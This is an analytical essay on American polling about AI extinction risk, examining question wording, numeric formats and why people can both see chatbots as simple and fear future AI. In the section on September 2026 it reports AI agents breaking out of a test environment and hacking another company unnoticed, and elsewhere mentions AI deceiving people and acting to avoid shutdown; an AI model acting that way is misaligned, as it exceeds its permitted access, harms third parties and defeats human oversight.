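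Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, combined these worries in an interview for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, said that people relate to it, and added, "I don't know where it's going to land." He would probably have told Quinnipiac's interviewers that he was also concerned about human survival.

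AI may have become a higher priority since these studies. The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI, Want More Federal Oversight* (2026) reports that, in September 2026, nearly two-thirds of registered voters said AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. However, voters could give this answer for any number of issues, and some were thinking about data centres in their area. Three months earlier, The Argument had let respondents choose only two issues, which must explain much of the gap between its 6% and CNN's nearly two-thirds.

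### How concern has changed, and among whom

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race has the longest record, and concern has not risen steadily. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 American adults were concerned, including 19% who were very concerned. An earlier question in that survey mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have influenced the answers. YouGov repeated the survey a few days later without that introduction and again found 46%.

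On 20 November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned about an AI catastrophe. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for the same concern in a survey of 1,110 adults that ended on 3 December 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Concern therefore fell while chatbots were becoming part of ordinary life, and had risen again by June 2025. The fall is too large to be chance, but the rise between March and June 2025 is barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

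Liberals account for much of the change since then. In 2023, YouGov found similar levels of concern among liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%). By September 2026, concern had risen 19 points to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Subgroup figures have wide margins of error, but a 19-point rise is too large to put down to chance.

Other polls from September 2026 also show a political gap. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump voters. But Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain", so the gap was among people with less extreme views. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap on AI risks in general, which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and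 29% of Republicans called very serious.

A year earlier, the Clearer Thinking study had found no link between political views and overall concern about AI. When YouGov asked about the most likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans included AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. Democrats had less room for AI in their answers because 56% of them included climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

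Trump's position may explain part of the shift. He opposes slowing AI development and has played down the danger, which gives Democrats a reason to take it more seriously and Republicans a reason not to. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, just before Trump returned to office, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI to act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. Liberals therefore seem to have changed their minds about AI fairly recently, rather than having been more hostile to it from the start. These surveys don't show why people changed their views, so Trump's influence remains a guess.

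Britain shows signs of a similar political divide. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in a range of AI uses. The study covered particular applications, not catastrophe, so the comparison with the United States is loose.

Age made a larger difference than politics in 2023. In YouGov's April survey, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were just as worried as younger people about nuclear weapons and world war, so they weren't less worried in general.

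People who are more familiar with AI don't seem less afraid of it, which suggests that the fear doesn't come mainly from ignorance. In that survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. Young people probably use AI more, which may account for part of the gap. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and 41% said they were, as did 43% of those who had worked in the technology industry. Travis M. likewise found no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were, though the study included only ten people who called themselves experts.

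### The warnings of September 2026

The September polls followed unusually alarming news. OpenAI had disclosed that, during a summer test, some of its AI agents broke out of the controlled environment and hacked another company. Neither company noticed at first. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%.

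Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Within days, Public First began interviewing people for a Politico poll.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

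There is less evidence that the news changed people's general opinion of AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the warnings, 53% did. Reuters found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest since polling on the question began in March, but chance could easily produce a three-point change.

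People could have become more worried about extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life. To measure that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and after the warnings. The Argument asked in June whether extinction was likely, while Politico asked in September how large a risk AI posed, so comparing their results can't show whether worry about extinction grew.

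The Clearer Thinking study included a small experiment on whether more detailed descriptions raise concern. Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence said that if one went wrong, it "could mean the end of all life on earth". Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. A news report about agents that broke out of a test may be more persuasive than a description of what might happen, and a resignation or a chief executive's appeal is another kind of evidence.

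The warnings probably made an existing fear more prominent, since Americans had been turning against AI well before September. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Quinnipiac's 55% in March was 11 points higher than a year earlier.

### How many expect a catastrophe soon

None of the main questions from September 2026 included a date. Quinnipiac asked about future systems, and Politico's respondents could have had any time frame in mind. The clearest evidence about timing is from April 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked about extinction within 10 years and within 50. The table compares its estimates with YouGov's results from the same month.

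| Belief among American adults, April 2023 | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no date given | YouGov | 44% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |

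Part of the drop from 44% to 22% may come from the change of pollster and the difference between "somewhat" and "moderately" likely. The drop from 22% to 9% is better evidence, because the same researchers used the same scale and changed only the time frame. More than half of the people who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years did not think it that likely within 10.

Rethink Priorities also checked whether people might be hiding their real views for fear of seeming unhinged. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, since people may be more candid about what others think than about their own views. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%. Both are somewhat above the 9% who said they thought so themselves, so a few people may have held back, but people may also be bad at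 guessing what others believe.

YouGov's April 2023 survey offers another check on the 9%. It found that 18% of adults thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade from any cause, and another 16% weren't sure. The 18% should include everyone who expected AI to end humanity by 2033, as well as those who expected a nuclear war or an act of God to do it, so the 9% is below that upper limit. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the decade.

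The same survey shows that people's answers to an undated question reveal little about when they expect a catastrophe. Although 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years. At least 19% of adults must therefore have given the first answer but not the second. Some may have had a very distant future in mind, but most probably hadn't thought about dates at all.

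*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, did cover the near future and reports that 63% of 2,000 adults believed AI could be used in dangerous ways "in the next few years". The question gave two examples of danger: developing weapons, such as biological or nuclear ones, and blackmailing users. Someone who expected only blackmail could therefore say yes, and the question was again about what could happen.

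The median member of the public on the forecasting panel described earlier saw only a 35% chance of an AI disaster by the end of 2050. Human extinction would have counted, but so would far smaller disasters, so the estimate should have been far higher if most people thought an AI catastrophe was coming soon.

We estimate very roughly that about 11% of Americans now expect AI to cause human extinction within ten years. In 2023, the share who expected this within ten years was about a fifth of the share who expected it with no time limit (9% compared with 44%). We applied that ratio to the 53% who told Yahoo/YouGov in 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. The true figure could be higher, because the ratio is more than three years old, and rapid progress and talk of rogue agents may since have made the danger seem closer. It would have to be several times higher for most Americans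 to expect a near-term catastrophe.

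## How question wording changes the answers

Answering a survey question takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and fits it to the available answers. These steps can go differently for two questions about the same technology, so a person can give answers that seem to conflict without being confused.

Suppose a pollster asks a woman what a chatbot does when it answers a question. She pictures the app on her phone, remembers asking it for a recipe, and assumes it found the recipe somewhere, so she answers that it looks things up in a database. A few minutes later the pollster asks whether future AI systems could threaten human survival. She pictures military drones and remembers a scientist's warning on the news. She feels uneasy but has no idea how likely the threat is, so she picks "somewhat concerned". Her answers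 contradict each other only if she had the same kind of AI in mind both times.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, describes an attempt to find out what people have in mind when they answer polls about AI. In 2025, the polling company Ipsos had found Americans almost evenly divided over whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks (42% to 41%), while Pew had found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults, selected to match the census, whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked the respondents what they had been picturing.

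Most respondents were thinking of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others were thinking of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they use. But their opinions depended more on whether they had considered AI's effects on society. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

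If the proportions were reversed, so that 64% of people considered society, overall agreement would fall from about 51% to 42% (0.36 × 62 + 0.64 × 31), even if nobody changed their mind about either kind of effect. Ipsos happened to find 42% agreement too, but it also found 41% disagreement, and reversing the proportions would produce only 29%. The two polls must therefore differ in some other way. Second Raven may have made it easier to give a neutral answer, since 30% of its respondents took neither side.

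Only about 180 people considered society, so the margin of error for that group is roughly 7 points, but a 31-point gap is far too large to be chance. A more serious problem is that people answered before they were interviewed. Someone who had just disagreed with the statement would naturally defend that answer by mentioning job losses, even if they hadn't thought of them before. To show that thinking about society makes people more negative, Second Raven would have needed to randomly assign people to think about one kind of effect or the other. People may also talk differently about AI when the interviewer is an AI. The statement was about products and services, so the study can't show what people picture when a pollster mentions extinction.

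In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people to different wordings of the same question. They asked roughly 500 people which of ten technologies use "artificial intelligence", and asked similar groups about "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" instead (the questionnaire is in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*). Only 36% of those asked about AI said that Google Search uses it, compared with 45% of those asked about machine learning and 52% of those asked about automation. In the AI group, 64% said that robots that interact with people use AI.

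In 2018, many people evidently used "AI" only for machines that talk or move on their own. Anyone who still does could think of ChatGPT as a better search engine and fear "AI" as something else. Fewer people probably do now, because chatbots were the most common answer when Pew asked in February 2026 what technology AI brings to mind.

### Prompted and unprompted fears

People mention a concern much more often when a pollster names it. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. According to Pew's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% chose the economy when it was one of five issues on a list, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. The share who gave an answer other than those five was 43% without the list and 8% with it.

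In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Long-term existential risk came up in 20% of the interviews, a category that included AI escaping human control but also shifts of power and the use of AI as a weapon. Work and the economy came up in 29%, and everyday uses in 63%. The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, so they may have been friendlier towards it than most people. The interviewer asked up to 12 questions, adapting them to earlier answers, so some people may have needed encouragement before they mentioned existential risk.

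*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a similar result from open-ended questions put to 300 Americans on Prolific. The 24% are the people whose answers showed they knew of the idea that AI could end humanity. The author warns that some participants didn't take every question seriously or contradicted themselves, and trusts the rise since earlier rounds more than the figure itself.

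Roughly a fifth to a quarter of people therefore raise the danger themselves, while 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about it. The gap of about 50 points may reflect concern that people already had but didn't mention. Few of the people who picked the economy from Pew's list during a financial crisis were probably inventing their concern. The unprompted figure is a better guide to what is on people's minds, and the prompted one to how they react when someone raises the subject.

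Earlier questions in a poll can also change the answers. In December 2008, 88% of Americans whom Pew Research Center had just asked to rate President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those it hadn't. A poll that opens with several questions about AI's dangers might raise concern about extinction in the same way. But when YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in April 2023, it got the same result whether or not it had first asked about "profound risks".

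Lists can lower a figure as well as raise it. When YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, far fewer chose AI than had said they were concerned about it. Pew Research Center (2019) tested a related difference on 4,581 American adults. Half ticked any misfortunes on a list, such as losing a home to foreclosure, that had happened to them or their close family. The other half answered yes or no to each one. Pew concluded that separate questions tend to be more accurate, and it now generally avoids tick lists. YouGov's list was more restrictive still, because people who feared three other dangers more had no answers left for AI.

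### Percentages and odds

Most polls about catastrophe ask for answers in words, such as "somewhat likely". When a poll asks for a number instead, the answer can depend enormously on how people have to write it, even though a number seems more precise.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the resulting 2023 report. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whom it recruited through Prolific. Williams notes in a post written with the institute that they came largely from the UK and the US. They were therefore better educated than the general public and not a random sample of it.

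The graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed members of the same group ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The institute then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

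| Median estimate of human extinction by 2100 | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, as odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. Taken literally, a 1 in 30 million chance makes extinction by AI a hundred times less likely than a given person's death from lightning.

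A list of examples can't have changed many people's beliefs that much. More likely, most of them thought extinction was very unlikely but had no number in mind. Someone expressing "hardly any chance" as a percentage will probably write 1% or 2%, because smaller percentages need awkward decimals. Odds can express smaller chances in whole numbers, such as 1 in 10,000.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change affected the answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a later test in which the researchers removed the least likely examples. Several people then gave the lowest probability still on the list, so the examples influenced at least some answers. Karger said these people may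 be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have meant that the risk is as low as it can be.

People also generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present risks. Someone who finds odds more alarming would need to give a lower probability in that format to express the same low level of worry, though this could hardly explain a 600,000-fold difference.

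Even well-informed people can give a probability that seems at odds with how they describe their outlook. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the probability at about 15% when asked. A listener who heard only the number would have thought she was very worried.

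The graduates' median for AI was a similar fraction of their median for all causes whether they answered in percentages (40%) or odds (50%). Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but it suggests that people have a more stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how likely any of them is.

### Why the average and the median can tell different stories

In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several studies asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, how likely humans were to go extinct within 50 years. According to *Public opinion about existential risk*, the studies' median answers ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a 100,000-fold difference. The averages ranged only from 11% to 18%, as did the share of people who put the chance at 50% or more.

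For example, suppose that in a group of 100 people, 85 say 0.001% and 15 say 80%. The median is 0.001% and the average is 12%. If the 85 say 1% instead, the median becomes a thousand times higher, but the average rises only to about 13%, because the 15 high answers account for almost all of it.

The median public estimate of extinction risk can therefore depend mostly on which number people use to mean "very unlikely", and the change to odds affected that number. The average depends mostly on how many people say 50% or more, and some of them may mean only that they don't know. Reporting the share of people above several thresholds, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, is more useful than reporting the median or the average alone.

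Estimates can differ a lot even when both surveys use percentages. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier work in which Americans gave a median chance of about 15% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with the graduates' 2%. The most common answer in that work was about 1%. Part of the gap between the medians may come from the difference in samples, but a reader who saw only the 15% figure could get a very different idea of public opinion from one who saw only the 2%.

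Expert estimates may have the same weakness. Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he expected the tournament's participants to be less affected than the public, because experts had mostly thought about the risks already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but at the time the institute had not tried the odds format on either group. The 2023 AI Impacts survey guarded against a similar problem by asking about timing in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that half of the researchers estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level.

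### Agreement, guessing and missing "don't know" answers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which is called acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center reports that it is more common among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger when an interviewer is present. In an experiment, Pew tested two forms of one of its regular questions about values. One form asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and the other asked them to choose between two opposing statements. The overall results and the pattern of answers by education were both very different between the two forms.

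This bias probably inflated agreement on another question in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. When they asked whether AI "is a technology that requires careful management", 84% agreed and 4% disagreed. The question didn't offer an alternative, such as leaving developers alone. The bias should matter less for the main catastrophe polls, because Quinnipiac and Politico asked people to choose a level of concern or risk rather than to agree that AI is dangerous.

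Scales also have an easy answer, though: the middle option. In May 2023, Verasight's *Fewer than a third think ChatGPT is good for society* found that 49% of 1,000 Americans neither agreed nor disagreed that it is. In Politico's poll, the 26% who saw a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity may include many people without a firm opinion. Excluding that 26% lowers the headline figure from 63% to 37%.

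Guessing is a bigger problem for Searchlight's question about how chatbots work, which apparently had no "don't know" option. People who guessed at random would have chosen each of the four descriptions about equally often. Only 6% said a human writes the replies, so random guesses can have added at most about 6 points to the 45% who chose the database, leaving at least about 39% who didn't choose it at random.

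An easier question in the same survey, about what chatbots do, supports a figure of about that size. Mishra reports that 5% of respondents said chatbots mainly play video games, 5% said they control robots and 4% said they manage spreadsheets. Those answers are so far off that many probably came from people who weren't paying attention.

But people who guess don't always pick at random. Suppose they ruled out the human writer and split evenly among the other three answers. Since 21% chose the script, guessing could then have added up to 21 points to each of the three. Subtracting all 21 points would leave 24% for the database and reduce the share who really think that chatbots guess the next word from 28% to 7%.

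The true figure could be below even 24%, since people who were guessing may have picked the database answer because it sounded sensible. "Looking up the exact answer" describes what many familiar computer programs do. Similarly, respondents who didn't know the technical meaning of "hallucination" seem to have relied on its everyday meaning.

A "don't know" option would help, though the evidence for how much is indirect. Pew Research Center (2023) asked people who had heard of ChatGPT how much chatbots would affect lawyers over the next 20 years, and 26% said they weren't sure. Asking people to guess, as the AIMS survey did when it asked when AI would become sentient, instead pushes unsure people to give an answer. A proper test would ask everyone how chatbots produce their answers and offer a "don't know" option to a random half of respondents.

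### How much of each belief wording could produce

Wording probably explains much of the 45% who chose the database, but not all. People interviewed in 2023 described something similar without being shown a list of answers, and 14% of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a search engine or a library. A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 14% to 39% of Americans had this idea before anyone suggested it. The range is wide because not everyone who believes this would express it in a metaphor, and some people who compare AI to a search engine may not believe it.

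Answers about whether a catastrophe is likely are also unreliable. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. If those 25% would call almost any disaster somewhat likely, and all of them said so about AI, subtracting them leaves 19%. This correction is crude because some people do fear aliens, but the result is close to the 20% to 24% who mention existential risk without being prompted.

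Question wording less easily explains why a majority express concern. Quinnipiac's cautious wording may have led many people with slight unease to choose "somewhat concerned," but the 38% who chose "very concerned" probably felt at least some unease.

Changes over time are more reliable than single figures if pollsters keep the question the same. But GovAI lists a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on public opinion about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) notes that its 2021 question about feelings towards AI described "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn human tasks, and that later versions used different wording, so the series has a break.

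People can come to understand the same question differently over time. When Pew asked Americans how often they interact with AI, the share who said several times a day or more fell from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024, then rose to 31% by June 2025. People can hardly have used less AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared. More likely, they began to think of AI as chatbots, which many had not yet tried, and stopped counting things like film recommendations.

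This objection applies less to YouGov's finding that concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. A question that exaggerates concern would have done so for both groups in both years. A new meaning of "AI" could explain the change only if liberals had adopted it and conservatives had not.

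## Why the same person can hold both beliefs

Two beliefs can each be common without anyone holding both, but poll totals can sometimes show that some people must hold both. If a share *a* of a population holds one belief and a share *b* holds the other, the share holding both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

This calculation gives the 39% minimum in the opening comparison, based on the 66% of American adults who chose the database or the script in the Searchlight survey and the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. The table applies the same calculation to single answers and also shows the product of the two shares, which is the overlap to expect if the two beliefs were unrelated.

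| How a chatbot answers | Share who chose it | Least possible overlap with the 73% | Overlap if unrelated | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks it up or follows a script | 66% | 39% | 48% | 66% |
| Looks it up | 45% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| Guesses the next word | 28% | 1% | 20% | 28% |

The totals therefore give almost no information about people who think chatbots work like autocomplete. The overlap could be as low as 1% only if everyone who was unconcerned thought chatbots guess the next word, and everyone who thought they use a database was worried. That is far-fetched, so the true figure is probably much closer to 20%.

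The 39% minimum is uncertain, partly because the two polls were thirteen months apart and alarming news about AI agents came out shortly before the second. Chance error alone could move the minimum by nearly 5 points. The minimum also assumes that every answer reflected a real belief. The earlier calculation about guessing allows for the possibility that only 24% really believed the database answer and everyone who chose the script answer was guessing. In that case, the minimum falls to zero.

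Counting only the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned also lowers the minimum overlap, from 39% to 4%. The totals show that many people have a simple picture of chatbots and are at least mildly concerned, but don't show whether many of them firmly expect disaster.

### Surveys that asked the same people about both

The Searchlight data could probably provide a better test. The institute released its full dataset, and its own analysis focused on attitudes towards AI, so a researcher could group respondents by how they think chatbots produce answers and compare the groups' attitudes. Mishra compared respondents by education, age and AI use, but not by how worried they were.

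The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in 2025 that comes closer. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults and scored them on how well they knew what AI can already do (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The 16 items included things AI can do, such as recommending films and translating, and things it can't, such as feeling genuine emotion or running a successful company. People with 12 or more correct answers counted as high scorers (24% of the sample), and people with 7 or fewer as low scorers (15%).

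The pollsters then described "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at almost all mental tasks, and asked whether various risks were good reasons not to build it. Among low scorers, 48% said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason, compared with 65% of the middle group and 79% of high scorers. Nearly half of the people who knew least about current AI took extinction seriously when a pollster raised it, but the people who knew most were much more likely to.

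This makes it hard to argue that fear of extinction comes mainly from ignorance about AI. However, a low score doesn't necessarily reflect a deflationary belief, because people could also lose points by overrating AI, for example by thinking it has emotions. Some items also tested knowledge of alarming facts. Just under half of respondents knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. People who knew these things would tend to score higher and worry more.

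Low scorers may also have been less willing to call anything a good reason. They were less likely than high scorers to accept the benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to build it, but the average difference was only 8 points, compared with 25 for the risks. A general reluctance to agree can therefore explain only part of the gap on risks.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, all with training or work experience in machine learning and most of them academic researchers. Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have agreed with both.

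But the experts' beliefs generally fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts who expected future AIs to be mere tools also tended to think that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Only a tenth of the people invited took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Still, the result suggests that people who think about AI for a living usually connect what they think it is with how dangerous they expect it to be.

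### Today's chatbot and tomorrow's machine

The simplest explanation is that one belief is about today's chatbots and the other is about future machines. A person who thinks a chatbot is little more than a search engine can still fear a machine that nobody has built yet, much as someone in 1930 could have thought the physics of the day harmless and still feared an atomic bomb.

Some people distinguish between current and future AI themselves. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the explanations given by the 31% of its American sample who disagreed. About 22% of those who disagreed wrote that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent thought AI might become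 a serious concern in a few years, "but currently it's just taking information and rewriting it".

This person had a deflationary view of current AI and accepted that AI could be dangerous later, but used the first belief as a reason to put off worrying about the second. Among those who rejected the statement, only 5% wrote that AI was not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to cause harm, which suggests that people don't commonly reason that AI is too simple to be dangerous. Another 9% wrote that humans would keep it under control. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more.

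These percentages probably understate how often people reason this way, because people don't always write down the belief behind an opinion. Nearly a quarter of those who disagreed wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and some of them may have thought so because AI seemed too simple. Still, few people seem to have treated the simplicity of today's AI as an obvious argument against future danger.

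Many experts also separate present methods from future risks. Only 27% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. But 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least half thought this without agreeing that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence.

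The public's forecasts are a problem for this explanation, because people who expect AI to stay much as it is have no reason to fear future AI more than today's. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2026 how AI would compare with professionals in ten years, they expected it to be only slightly better at most tasks than it already was. Most Swedes said AI would never do every job as well as people.

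More people seem to expect such a machine when a pollster describes it. Bryson Gillette found that 67% of adults, and 54% of low scorers, thought someone would develop superhuman AI. But the pollsters had just told them that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, so their answers may partly be a reaction to the description.

People's idea of a dangerous machine may come from stories rather than from imagining better and better chatbots. In the older British survey *Scary Robots*, 25% of respondents thought AI meant robots. Of the stories about AI that the researchers presented, respondents knew those about automation best, followed by those about AI becoming more powerful than humans. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people think about social issues, interviewed people about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. Interviewees had little idea how predictive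 algorithms work, and sometimes took them for "fortune-tellers", but they readily talked about robot takeovers.

If people's fear of AI comes from stories, they can have it without expecting rapid progress. The same person could give YouGov modest predictions about translation and driving, then tell Quinnipiac that future AI might threaten human survival, without comparing the two answers. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that people expect rapid progress. But when Pew asked Americans which technology AI brings to mind, only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and most of the people Second Raven interviewed had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT. Takeover stories would therefore have to come to mind mainly when a question mentions extinction, and researchers haven't asked people what they picture when they hear such a question.

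### Harm without a mind

A machine doesn't need thoughts or feelings to do damage. According to Pauketat and colleagues, 48% of American adults agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In the Sentience Institute's survey that year, only 19% said that any AI was already sentient. If both figures are right, at least 29% of adults thought AI was likely to cause extinction without believing that any existing AI was sentient. Some of them may have expected sentient AI later, so the figures don't show that they thought a machine without feelings could destroy humanity.

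The institute's experiments with Corion, a fictional AI assistant, test the idea more directly. In the first two, autonomy and feelings each made participants perceive more harm from AI, but participants tended to infer one from the other, so it wasn't clear which one worried them.

To separate autonomy from sentience, Pauketat and colleagues ran a third experiment in which Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Each participant read explicitly whether Corion had each quality. One group, for example, read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals but had no senses, moods or emotions. The fourth experiment repeated this with about twice as many people and left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they clashed with ideas people already had.

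The table shows how much each quality raised perceived harm from AI, in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximations calculated from the published test statistics as 2√(*F*/*N*), where *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them and *N* is the number of participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
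|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| Second | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| Third | 741 | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| Fourth | 1,451 | 0.11 | No clear effect |

Once people knew whether Corion was autonomous, whether it had feelings no longer clearly affected how harmful they thought AI was. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience raised perceived harm in the second experiment because people assumed that a Corion with feelings would also act on its own. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment somewhat supports this. A different news climate may also have contributed to the change in results, since the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release.

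People can evidently worry about a machine that acts on its own whether or not it feels anything. This helps explain how someone could fear a "stochastic parrot" that has no inner life. It explains less well how someone could fear AI while believing that it looks up answers in a database, because a program that waits for questions and looks up the answers has neither feelings nor autonomy.

The Corion with neither quality is the closest match to such a program, and the researchers predicted that people who read about it would feel least threatened. But in the fourth experiment, no version of Corion differed reliably from any other in how harmful it made AI seem. Autonomy had a tiny overall effect. In a random pairing of someone who read about an autonomous Corion with someone who read about a passive one, the first would give AI the higher harm rating only about 53% of the time.

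One reason may be that participants rated AI in general, and learning that one assistant is passive need not change their views of other systems. In any case, most of the worry must have come from something other than the description.

Some people think AI would need a mind to be dangerous. One respondent told Rethink Priorities that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion. Another didn't see AI as a big problem because they didn't think it could be conscious. Such answers were rare, but they show that not everyone finds it obvious that AI could do harm without a mind.

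### People as the danger

Many Americans are more worried about the people who use AI than about AI itself. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

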